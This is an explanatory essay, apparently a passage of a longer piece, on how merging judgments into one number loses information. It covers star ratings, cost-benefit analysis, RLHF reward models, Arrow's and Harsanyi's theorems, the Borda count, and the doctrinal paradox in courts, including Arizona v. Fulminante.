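# What is lost when judgments become a single number: votes, health gains, cost-benefit analysis and reward models

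## What a single number keeps and what it drops

Many decisions rest on a single number that stands in for many judgments. A restaurant's average rating combines its reviewers' opinions. Health services compare treatments by how many years of good-quality life each adds for the money spent, and regulators subtract the costs of a rule from its benefits in dollars. Companies that build AI chatbots train them to raise a score that reflects people's choices between responses. Mathematicians call a single number a scalar, as opposed to a list of numbers, a ranking or a text. Two fields study where such numbers come from. Decision theory deals mainly with one person's preferences, and social choice theory deals with how to merge many people's preferences into one decision.

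Merging judgments into a single number always loses information. In *Information and invariance in normative choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1986) argued that we can assess any principle of choice by the information it uses and the information it rules out. *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* (Sen, 2011) gives the example of majority voting, which counts votes but takes no direct account of how rich or poor the voters are, or how intensely they care. Since every procedure drops some information, doing so is not an objection by itself. It is more useful to ask which information is dropped, and whether including it would have changed the decision.

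### Orders and distances

Ordinal information gives only the order of the options, while cardinal information also gives the size of the differences between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order can represent this ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1.

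Ordinal numbers show only a ranking, so arithmetic on them can mislead. For example, one gamble on a fair coin might lead to outcomes numbered 2 or 4, and another to outcomes numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers are only ordinal, the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10, which would raise the second average to 5. The second gamble would then have the higher average, even though the ranking of the outcomes is the same.

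The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure the distances between options. The traveller compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a ticket that wins either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she finds the two equally good. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. The zero point and the unit are free choices, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would work equally well.

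Even these richer numbers do not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers can give identical answers to every lottery question even though one is thrilled by Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. Judging that one person's gain outweighs another's loss requires an interpersonal comparison, which the lottery method does not supply. Averaging star ratings treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, and one reviewer's step as equal to another's.

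### When one number per option is enough

Numbers represent a person's preferences when the option she prefers always has the higher number and options she likes equally have the same number. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she either prefers one or likes them equally. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she also likes A at least as much as C.

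The three cities show why both conditions matter. Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Cardiff's number would have to be higher than Bangkok's, Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's and Amsterdam's higher than Cardiff's, which is impossible. Now suppose she ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam but cannot rank Bangkok above, below or level with either. Any number for Bangkok will be higher than Cardiff's, lower or the same, so it implies a comparison she has not made.

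When the traveller's preferences are complete and transitive, finding the numbers is easy. Each city's number can be a count of the cities it is at least as good as, including itself. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, the counts are 3, 2 and 1. Transitivity ensures that a better city's count includes every city in a worse city's count, plus at least the better city itself. Completeness ensures that the counts never rank a pair the traveller has left unranked. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms add two conditions on preferences among lotteries, continuity and independence. Anyone who meets all four conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility, a cardinal score that weights the worth of each prize by its probability.

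The best-known defence of transitivity as a condition on reasonable preferences is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with A again but thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier trades, which is open to doubt. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, also argue that transitivity can fail when different features stand out in different comparisons, such as speed between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", and that a fully described car's worth cannot depend on which car it is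 compared with.

Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgments a person has but does not require her to have one about every pair of options. If economists define preference as whatever a person chooses, completeness follows automatically, since she has to choose something. Data from any form that forces an answer will likewise look complete, even if the person's judgments were not.

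### Three steps and six losses

Somebody asks people a question, merges the answers and publishes a result. Information can disappear at each of these steps: collecting, combining and reporting.

If a review site asks only for stars, a diner who found the fish superb and the service dreadful enters a three, and the site doesn't collect the reasons. It also misses the opinions of people who don't post. *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, a 2025 paper, describes two hotels with identical averages, one with glowing and furious reviews and the other with reviews consistently around four stars. Guests with middling views of the first hotel may not have posted. More information is lost when the site averages the ratings and reports "3.0" without a bar chart showing how they were spread. If the site kept the individual ratings, it can still publish the chart, but to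 recover reasons it never asked for, it has to go back to its customers.

Six kinds of information can go missing along the way.

- Intensity is how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Three friends slightly prefer the comedy, two can't stand it, and a show of hands records three to two.
- Distribution is who holds which view, or who gains and who bears the cost. The average noise on a street falls after the bus stop moves, though the house now beside it gets much louder.
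- Grounds are the criteria and reasons that support a judgment. Two teachers give an essay the same mark, one for its argument in spite of the prose and the other for its prose in spite of the argument.
- Comparability is whether two options can be ranked at all, even as equals. Someone who cannot rank a week with an old friend against a week alone in the mountains still has to give each a mark out of ten.
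- Confidence is how sure the judge or the estimate is. A plumber's quote of $400 from a photograph looks the same in the budget as a quote of $400 after a morning under the sink.
- Limits are claims, such as rights, that people hold not to be open to trade against other goods. A vegetarian will not order the steak at any discount, but if a score adds points for taste and cheapness, a deep enough discount puts the steak first.

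A single number can sometimes preserve limits. On a finite menu, the vegetarian can rank every meatless dish above every meat dish, and ordinary numbers can represent that ranking. But when quantities vary continuously, no standard utility function can represent a preference that gives one good absolute priority over another. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*.

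Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom also rules out absolute priority. It implies that however bad an outcome is, a person will accept some small enough chance of it in exchange for a modest improvement. Many people deny that they would accept any chance of death for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

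### Two restaurants with three stars

The information a single number drops matters for a decision when two situations can get the same number but call for different choices. Otherwise, losing that information does not affect the decision.

Suppose two restaurants have ten reviews each. The first has ten threes. The second has five ones and five fives. Both average three stars. Suppose also that each review is equally likely to describe the evening a new diner would have. Which restaurant she should pick depends on what bad, middling and excellent evenings are worth to her:

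| Diner | Worth of a one-, three- and five-star evening | Expected worth, ten threes | Expected worth, five ones and five fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0, 8, 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Adventurous | 0, 2, 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Indifferent to risk | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 5 |

The cautious diner should go to the first restaurant and the adventurous one to the second. The average leaves out information they both need to choose. The third diner loses nothing by looking only at the average, and neither does a guidebook editor who leaves out every restaurant below two stars, since both restaurants stay in. The reasons behind the ratings can change the answer again. If the ones came from people who wanted steak and the fives from vegetarians, a vegetarian isn't gambling and should book the second restaurant.

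Shoppers respond to the spread and number of ratings, which an average leaves out. In *Higher Dispersion and Volume of Consumer Product Ratings Increases Product Preferences*, Ranucci, van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2026) showed 265 American adults four fictional brands each of pens, mugs, clocks and restaurants. Every brand averaged about 5.5 out of 10, but each had either 50 or 20 ratings, either bunched together or spread out. For restaurants, 151 participants picked a brand with spread-out ratings and 114 picked one with bunched ratings. A brand with 50 ratings was the choice of 180 participants, and 85 chose one with 20. The preference for spread-out ratings was modest, and for mugs and clocks it was too small to distinguish from chance.

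The experiment shows that people choose differently, but not that they should. Ranucci and colleagues suspect a bias toward the most enthusiastic reviews, and suggest showing a confidence interval around the average. A fuller display can also mislead. The preference for more ratings is odd, because 50 ratings that average 5.5 are mostly better evidence that a restaurant is mediocre.

### The case for numbers

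Decisions made without a number still involve trade-offs. A committee that weighs safety against cost by feel still accepts some risk to save money, but nobody can see how much risk it accepts for a given saving or compare that with last year's decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as the main weakness of intuitive weighing, which has practical advantages but no efficient way of keeping decisions consistent.

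A common scale can expose inconsistencies that case-by-case judgment hides. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) compared 587 American interventions by their cost per year of life saved. The median cost was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control. Someone who defends the spending on toxin control may have good reasons, such as who is exposed and whether they agreed to it, but given these figures they need to state them.

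Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (1996) made the same case for regulation in *Is There a Role for Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Arrow, whose own theorem sets limits on methods for merging rankings, and his ten co-authors argued that shifting effort among existing rules could save many more lives at the same cost. The estimated cost per life saved ran as high as $6.3 trillion, for a hazardous-waste listing of wood-preserving chemicals. But they wanted agencies to remain free to override the total for reasons such as fairness. They also asked agencies to publish the uncertainty around their estimates and the effects on important subgroups, and to keep quantified effects from crowding out important unquantified ones.

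Numbers have a further attraction: an algorithm can maximize them.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses that property to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators, the people who supply judgments for training, typically see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer pools these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores each response. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely an annotator is to prefer the higher-scoring response. The reward model can also score responses that no annotator has seen. Training then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for drifting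 too far from its starting point.

Developers discard some of what annotators express before fitting any score. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* reports that annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preferences on an eight-point scale with no tie, so someone with no preference still had to lean one way. Lambert adds that almost all developers reduce comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" for training, which removes the strength of each preference. Helpfulness, honesty, tone and length all go into the one score. Lambert also doubts that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms fit this setting, because annotators' preferences drift as they work, depend on how the question is framed and can run in cycles.

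*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the score pooled from many annotators partly to the developer's choices, including how to sample the comparisons and which statistical model to fit, so the score is not a neutral "human preference". Training can magnify small errors in this score. Halpern and colleagues warn that when training pushes hard toward high scores, even a slight gap between the scores of two responses can make the language model produce one far more often than the other.

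## Ranking by votes: Arrow's theorem

Annotators who pick the better of two chatbot responses are casting votes of a kind, and the difficulties of merging votes are much older than AI. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found that majority votes can go round in a circle. Suppose a town can afford one new building project, and three councillors rank the options:

| | First | Second | Third |
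|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Library | Park | Pool |
| Bob | Park | Pool | Library |
| Carla | Pool | Library | Park |

Ann and Carla prefer the library to the park, Ann and Bob prefer the park to the pool, and Bob and Carla prefer the pool to the library. Every project loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. Each councillor's ranking is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the council combines them.

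If the council votes on two projects and then sets the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the outcome, so a chair who has seen the ballots can pick the order that gives her the project she wants. If the council starts with the library and the park, the library wins and then loses to the pool. If it starts with the park and the pool, the park wins and then loses to the library. If it starts with the pool and the library, the pool wins and then loses to the park.

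### Arrow's five conditions

Perhaps majority voting on pairs is just a bad method. For more than a century and a half, people who studied the problem proposed particular methods and examined their faults. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, worked in the other direction: he listed what an acceptable method should do and asked which methods do it. He proved that when there are three or more options, none does. He developed the result in a 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, and revised the conditions in its second edition. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five:

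- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every combination of rankings that the voters might submit.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two. If Bob changes his mind about the pool, that cannot affect whether the group puts the library above the park.
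- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose every preference automatically becomes the group's.

Majority voting on pairs meets all of these except social ordering. Copying Ann's ballot meets all of them except non-dictatorship.

In the 1950 paper, Arrow derived unanimity from independence and two other conditions rather than assuming it. The two conditions are that moving an option up voters' ballots never makes it lose a group preference, and that no group preference is fixed regardless of what voters want.

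In the smallest interesting case, with three voters, three options and no ties, there are more than 10^168 ways to assign a group ranking to every possible set of ballots. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) showed that unanimity and independence leave only eight rules for comparing a pair of options. Three of them each copy one particular voter. The other five are majority rule, a minority rule that sides with whoever is outvoted, and three rules that each contradict one particular voter unless all three voters agree.

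Each of those five rules produces a cycle for some set of ballots. Majority rule produces one on the ballots above, and minority rule produces the same cycle in reverse. The rule that contradicts Ann produces one if Bob's and Carla's ballots stay the same and Ann ranks the pool first, the park second and the library third. Bob disagrees with her about the pool and the park, so the group reverses her and prefers the park to the pool. Carla disagrees with her about the park and the library, so the group prefers the library to the park. But all three prefer the pool to the library, so the group must too, which completes the cycle.

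### Why a dictator appears

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a short argument that covers any finite number of voters. It shows that any method meeting the first four conditions has a dictator. The library, park and pool can stand for any three options on a longer list.

1. If every voter ranks the pool either first or last, the group must also rank it first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. Suppose it did not, so that the library ranked at least level with the pool, and the pool at least level with the park. Now let every voter put the park above the library. Since the pool sits at one end of every ballot, they can do this without moving anything past it. By independence, the group's comparisons with the pool stay the same, so the library still ranks at least level with the park. But every voter now prefers the park to the library,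 and unanimity requires the group to agree. That is a contradiction.
2. Start with the pool last on every ballot, which puts it last for the group. Let the voters move it to the top of their ballots one at a time. Once they have all done so, the group must rank it first. It can never sit in the middle, so a single voter's move takes it from last to first. Call her Dora.
3. Dora decides between the library and the park. Let her rank the library first, then the pool, then the park. Voters who moved before her keep the pool first, voters after her keep it last, and all of them order the library and the park however they like. On the library and the pool, every ballot matches the moment just before Dora's move, when the group had the pool last. So the group prefers the library to the pool. On the pool and the park, every ballot matches the moment just after her move, when the group had the pool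 first. So the group prefers the pool to the park, and therefore the library to the park. By independence, the group will prefer the library to the park whenever Dora does. The same argument works with the two swapped.
4. Repeat the argument with the park as the option that moves up the ballots. It yields a voter who decides between the library and the pool. But Dora's move in step 2 changed the group's order of those two while everyone else's ballot stayed the same, so this voter must be Dora. Letting the library move up shows that she also decides between the pool and the park. Dora is a dictator.

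A council's ranking can contain a cycle before anyone assigns scores, and no scores can represent a ranking with a cycle. Publishing the ranking instead of scores would not help. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves that any method meeting the other four conditions will, on some ballots, produce a cycle through every option, which leaves no first or last place to report.

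Information is lost at the two earlier steps, collecting and combining. The ballots record only the order in which each voter ranks the options. Independence then requires the method to rank each pair of options using only how voters ordered that pair. Majority votes on connected legal questions can contradict each other in a similar way.

### The Borda count

A method that always produces a ranking has to break one of the other conditions. The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, breaks independence. Each ballot gives zero points to its last option, one to the option above it, two to the next, and so on. The option with the most points wins. On the three ballots that produced the cycle, every project gets three points, so they tie.

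Now suppose there are five councillors. Three rank the library first, the park second and the pool third. The other two rank the park first, the pool second and the library third.

| | Points from three councillors | Points from two councillors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Park | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Pool | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The park wins. If the council then finds that it has no site for a pool and recounts without that option, the library wins by three points to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about the library or the park. A councillor who wants the park could therefore help it win by proposing a pool that everyone likes less than the park. Arrow defended independence with a similar example, in which removing a candidate whom every voter ranked below the winner turned the win into a tie.

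Defenders of the Borda count can reply that the two park supporters ranked the pool between the park and the library, which suggests that they see a wide gap between those two. The count uses distance on the ballot as a rough sign of how strongly voters feel. This is a poor measure because the distance depends on which other options happen to be listed. The same ballots could come from three library supporters who care passionately and two park supporters who hardly care at all.

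According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" in "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is misleading. In the 2000 US presidential election, independence would mean that the group's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore could not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, which seems right. But it also could not depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives a weaker condition that the Borda count does satisfy. Under this condition, the group's ranking of two options can depend on how each voter orders them and on how many other options the voter places between them. The chapter also links Borda scores to the training of language models on preferences.

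The count also rewards dishonesty. If two of the three library supporters pretend to like the park least, the library wins by six points to five. Borda is said to have answered that his method was meant for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had recommended similar methods centuries earlier, wanted voters to swear an oath first.

### What the ballots never asked

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traced the impossibility largely to missing information. Arrow had excluded interpersonal comparisons because, like most economists of the 1940s, he thought they were meaningless. Ballots in his framework therefore cannot show whether the library would mildly disappoint Bob or make him miserable, or how his reaction compares with Ann's delight.

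Together, Arrow's other conditions also prevent a method from using information about what the options are. If people vote the same way on two pairs of options, the result must be the same for both pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Paul votes for a proposal to transfer money from Peter to Paul, and Peter votes against it. They would vote the same way if Peter were poor and Paul were rich, so a method that uses only votes has to treat taking from the rich and taking from the poor alike.

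To see what comparisons add, suppose that we could measure each councillor's welfare under each project on a common scale from 0 to 100:

| | Ann | Bob | Carla | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 100 | 4 | 64 | 168 | 4 |
| Park | 49 | 49 | 25 | 123 | 25 |
| Pool | 36 | 36 | 81 | 153 | 36 |

Ann, Bob and Carla still have the rankings that produced the cycle, but the council can now rank the projects by total welfare, which puts the library first, or by the welfare of the worst-off person, which puts the pool first. Neither method can produce a cycle, because each ranks the projects by a single number.

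Knowing intensity alone is not enough, because lottery questions do not fix the unit of each councillor's scale. If we double all of Bob's numbers, the totals are 172 for the library, 172 for the park and 189 for the pool, so the pool moves from second place to first. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when voters give cardinal numbers, if there is no way to compare those numbers between people.

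Even limited comparisons between people are enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. To find the worst-off person, the council needs to know only who would be better off than whom. To rank the totals, it needs to compare the sizes of gains and losses, but it doesn't need to know who is better off overall, because adding ten to all of Bob's numbers would raise every total equally. The comparisons don't have to be exact either. Sen points out that we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, even if we can't put everyone's welfare on a precise scale.

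Once such comparisons are allowed, both rules satisfy a numerical version of Arrow's conditions, and the council has to choose between them on ethical grounds. If it built the library instead of the pool, Ann would gain 64 points of welfare, Bob would lose 32 and Carla would lose 17. Utilitarians would build the library because they want the largest total, while someone who gives priority to the worst off would build the pool. John Rawls defended this kind of priority in his theory of justice, although he applied it to income and other general-purpose resources, not to welfare.

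The total ignores how satisfaction is distributed, and Sen objects that maximizing it can make a bad situation worse. If a disability reduces the enjoyment someone gets from each dollar, maximizing the total gives her fewer dollars. He also doubts that satisfaction is the right thing to compare. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things, and measuring their satisfaction would then hide how badly off they are. So the council faces an ethical choice about what to measure as well as how to combine it.

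Voters can also give comparable judgments in words. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option on a shared scale, such as "excellent", "good", "acceptable" and "poor". With an odd number of voters, ranking the options by their median grade meets Arrow's conditions, again suitably restated. The result can differ from those of both the council's other rules. The pool comes last when the options are ranked by the median of their welfare numbers. Grading avoids Arrow's theorem only if voters mean roughly the same thing by "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if their standards can differ without limit, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

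### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave a powerful argument for adding up individual scores in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries, and the group's, meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He also assumed that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's score for any option is a weighted sum of the individuals' scores, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

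Because the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, its score can depend only on the individuals' scores. Suppose one option gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Bob 10. A coin toss between the two has an expected score of 5 for each of them. The group also maximizes expected utility, so its score for the toss must be the average of its scores for the two options. The same requirement applies to any options and any odds, and only a weighted sum of the individuals' scores, with or without an added constant, always meets it. Scoring by the worst-off person fails because each option would get 0 but the toss would get 5.

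The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both people a chance. He accepted the axioms for one person's choices but denied that a group has to obey the independence axiom, since a group may care how fairly it reaches an outcome.

Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. If we double Bob's numbers, we have to halve his weight to keep the group's ranking the same, so someone still has to compare his gains with Ann's.

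Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, raised the deeper problem that the numbers in the sum need not measure welfare. Suppose the table of projects gives the councillors' true welfare, but all three are cautious, and their lottery answers match the square roots of those figures. Ann's numbers are then 10 for the library, 7 for the park and 6 for the pool. She would find the park exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the library and otherwise the pool, even though the gamble offers an average welfare of 52 and the park only 49.

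With equal weights, the square roots add up to 20 for the library, 19 for the park and 21 for the pool. The pool wins, although the library has the highest total welfare. Harsanyi's assumptions all hold and the group maximizes a sum, but a utilitarian would have chosen the library. In this example, a gain in welfare adds more to the sum when it goes to someone who is badly off, because square roots rise fastest at the low end.

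Defenders of Harsanyi can deny that there is any separate scale of "true welfare". John Broome has argued that our idea of how much better one outcome is than another comes partly from how we weigh outcomes, including under risk. If so, the numbers derived from preferences between lotteries are a natural measure of welfare. But if welfare has its own scale, Harsanyi's theorem shows how a consistent group would combine attitudes to risk, and maximizing total welfare needs further justification.

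### When majorities agree on a ranking

Majority voting works without this extra information if the voters' rankings are similar enough, for example if they are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in a line, such as from left to right or from cheap to expensive, so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority votes between pairs of options always produce a ranking.

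In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears share a pot of porridge. Papa Bear wants it as hot as possible and Mama Bear as cold as possible. Baby Bear prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Mama and Baby vote for warm over hot, and Papa and Baby vote for both warm and hot over cold, so the group's ranking is warm, hot, cold.

Baby Bear is the median voter, with as many favourites hotter than his as colder. His favourite always wins, because everyone who likes colder porridge than he does votes with him against anything hotter, and the reverse holds against anything colder. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because the method no longer has to handle every combination of ballots. But the vote still doesn't measure how strongly each bear feels, so warm porridge wins even if Papa Bear hates it and the other two barely notice the difference.

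If preferences are single-peaked along a line of three options, no voter ranks the middle one last. The library, the park and the pool each come last on one councillor's ballot, so no ordering of the three meets this condition. Disputes over how to divide something are especially prone to cycles. Suppose that three people vote on how to share $90. An equal split between the first two loses to $60 for the second and $30 for the third. That loses to $30 for the first and $60 for the third, which loses to the original split. Sen concludes that majority voting is a poor guide to questions of welfare, which are usually about distribution. Discussion may help on other questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked.

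If three voters ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of ballots would produce a cycle, or about 6 percent. Real voters don't choose at random, so estimating the actual rate requires real ballots. In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014), Adrian Van Deemen reviewed studies covering 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of them, or about 9 percent. That may be an overestimate, since researchers are more likely to write up an election that has a cycle. A council that finds a cycle can choose by lot, as in maximal lotteries, or use a rule such as the Borda count.

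## A court of three judges: verdicts without their reasons

Arrow's theorem needs at least three options, so a court that chooses only between "liable" and "not liable" might seem safe from it. But judges also have to give reasons, and majorities on the reasons can contradict the majority on the verdict. Suppose a company sues its supplier for breach of contract. The law makes the supplier liable only if the two had a valid contract and the supplier's conduct broke it. Three judges hear the case:

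| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Baker | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Clark | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge Baker thinks the contract was invalid, but that the supplier's conduct would have broken a valid one. All three judges apply the law correctly to their own findings. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court counts votes on liability alone, and the supplier wins by two to one. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes separately on the contract's validity and on the breach, then applies the law to the results. The judges accept each premise by two to one, so the supplier loses.

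The law professors Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox in *The One and the Many* (1993). The paradox can be more extreme than in the contract case. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three workers who own a company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the purchase makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the purchase, even though each claim passes by two votes to one.

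### The List-Pettit theorem

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that a cleverer way of counting votes would not remove the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true. It assumes that each person's judgments are complete (she accepts every claim or its opposite), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts any claim on the list that follows from others she accepts). No method can guarantee group judgments with the same three properties and also meet three conditions:

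- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of judgments that such people could hold.
- Anonymity: if two members swap all their judgments, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on how the members judged that claim, and the same rule applies to every claim.

The contract case proves the theorem for three people. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equal support must get the same treatment, so the court has to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, and therefore that there was a contract, which it has rejected.

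The argument extends to any larger odd number of judges. We can add judges in pairs, one who says yes to both premises and one who says no to both, so that each of the three claims gains one yes and one no. An even-numbered court can split equally on whether both premises are true, and then it has to accept both answers or neither. Since the proof does not rely on majority rule, it also applies to a two-thirds rule or any other threshold.

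The Condorcet cycle is an example of the same problem. We can treat a ranking as a set of judgments, such as "the library is better than the park". The council's majorities accepted three such judgments that cannot all be true.

In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) used this translation to derive Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from a more general theorem about judgments. The general theorem keeps universal domain but replaces the other two conditions with counterparts of Arrow's independence and unanimity, so the group can use different rules for different claims. If the claims have enough logical connections between them, only a dictatorship meets these conditions and gives complete and consistent results for every combination of judgments.

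Rankings of three or more options have enough connections, but the contract case does not. For example, the court could say yes to "valid contract", "breach" or "liable" only when all three judges do, and otherwise say no. Its findings would never conflict, and no judge would be a dictator. But this rule would violate systematicity, because a finding against the supplier would need three votes and a finding in its favour only one.

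Some of Arrow's conditions may also be less appropriate for courts than for elections. In 1982 Frank Easterbrook used Arrow's theorem to argue that courts with several judges are prone to inconsistency. Kornhauser and Sager replied in *Unpacking the Court* (1986) that a vote among judges is meant to find the correct answer, whereas an election is meant to reflect what voters want. If one judge were infallible, it would be best to let her decide every case.

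### A confession in prison

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), whether a man sentenced to death got a new trial depended on how the U.S. Supreme Court's votes were counted. Oreste Fulminante was in federal prison for another crime when he told a fellow inmate that he had murdered his 11-year-old stepdaughter. The inmate, a paid FBI informant, had offered to protect him from other prisoners in return for the truth. Arizona used the confession at Fulminante's murder trial, and he was convicted and sentenced to death. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial without the confession, and Arizona took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

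The justices considered three questions. Did the informant coerce the confession? If so, could the conviction still stand provided the use of the confession was harmless, meaning that beyond a reasonable doubt it made no difference to the verdict? And was it harmless in this case?

| Justices | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on their own views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
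| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | No, 5–4 |

Together, the majority answers to the three questions required a new trial. But if each justice had voted on the outcome according to their own analysis, the conviction would have stood by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy believed that the informant had not coerced the confession, but he accepted the majority's finding that he had, to give the Arizona court "a clear mandate" in a capital case. His vote decided the matter, and Fulminante won a new trial by five votes to four.

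Justices rarely yield in this way. Rogers (1991), in *I Vote This Way Because I'm Wrong*, examined about 150 Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have deferred to colleagues on one issue and perhaps changed the result. No justice deferred in any of them, though Rogers found six apparent exceptions elsewhere. In a 1989 case about whether a company could sue Pennsylvania for clean-up costs, Justice White argued for six pages that the statute did not allow the suit, then accepted the majority's opposite view and cast the deciding vote to allow it. Justice Scalia, conversely, thought that the statute allowed the suit but the Constitution did not, and he voted according to his own analysis. Rogers objects that the law becomes harder to determine if justices can choose, without explanation, when to defer.

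### Ways out and their costs

Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, because the court votes on some claims and derives the others. The verdict follows from the court's stated reasons, but the court may have to overrule a majority of its members on the verdict, or even all of them, as in the workers' case. The members also have to agree on which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that the same claim may be a premise for one person and a conclusion for another.

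A case that appears to raise one question can raise two. Cohen (2010), in *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox*, notes that justices may disagree both about whether a precedent covers the case and about whether to keep the precedent. A single justice who is willing to overturn it can change who wins, so Cohen advises lawyers to ask courts to overturn precedents more often.

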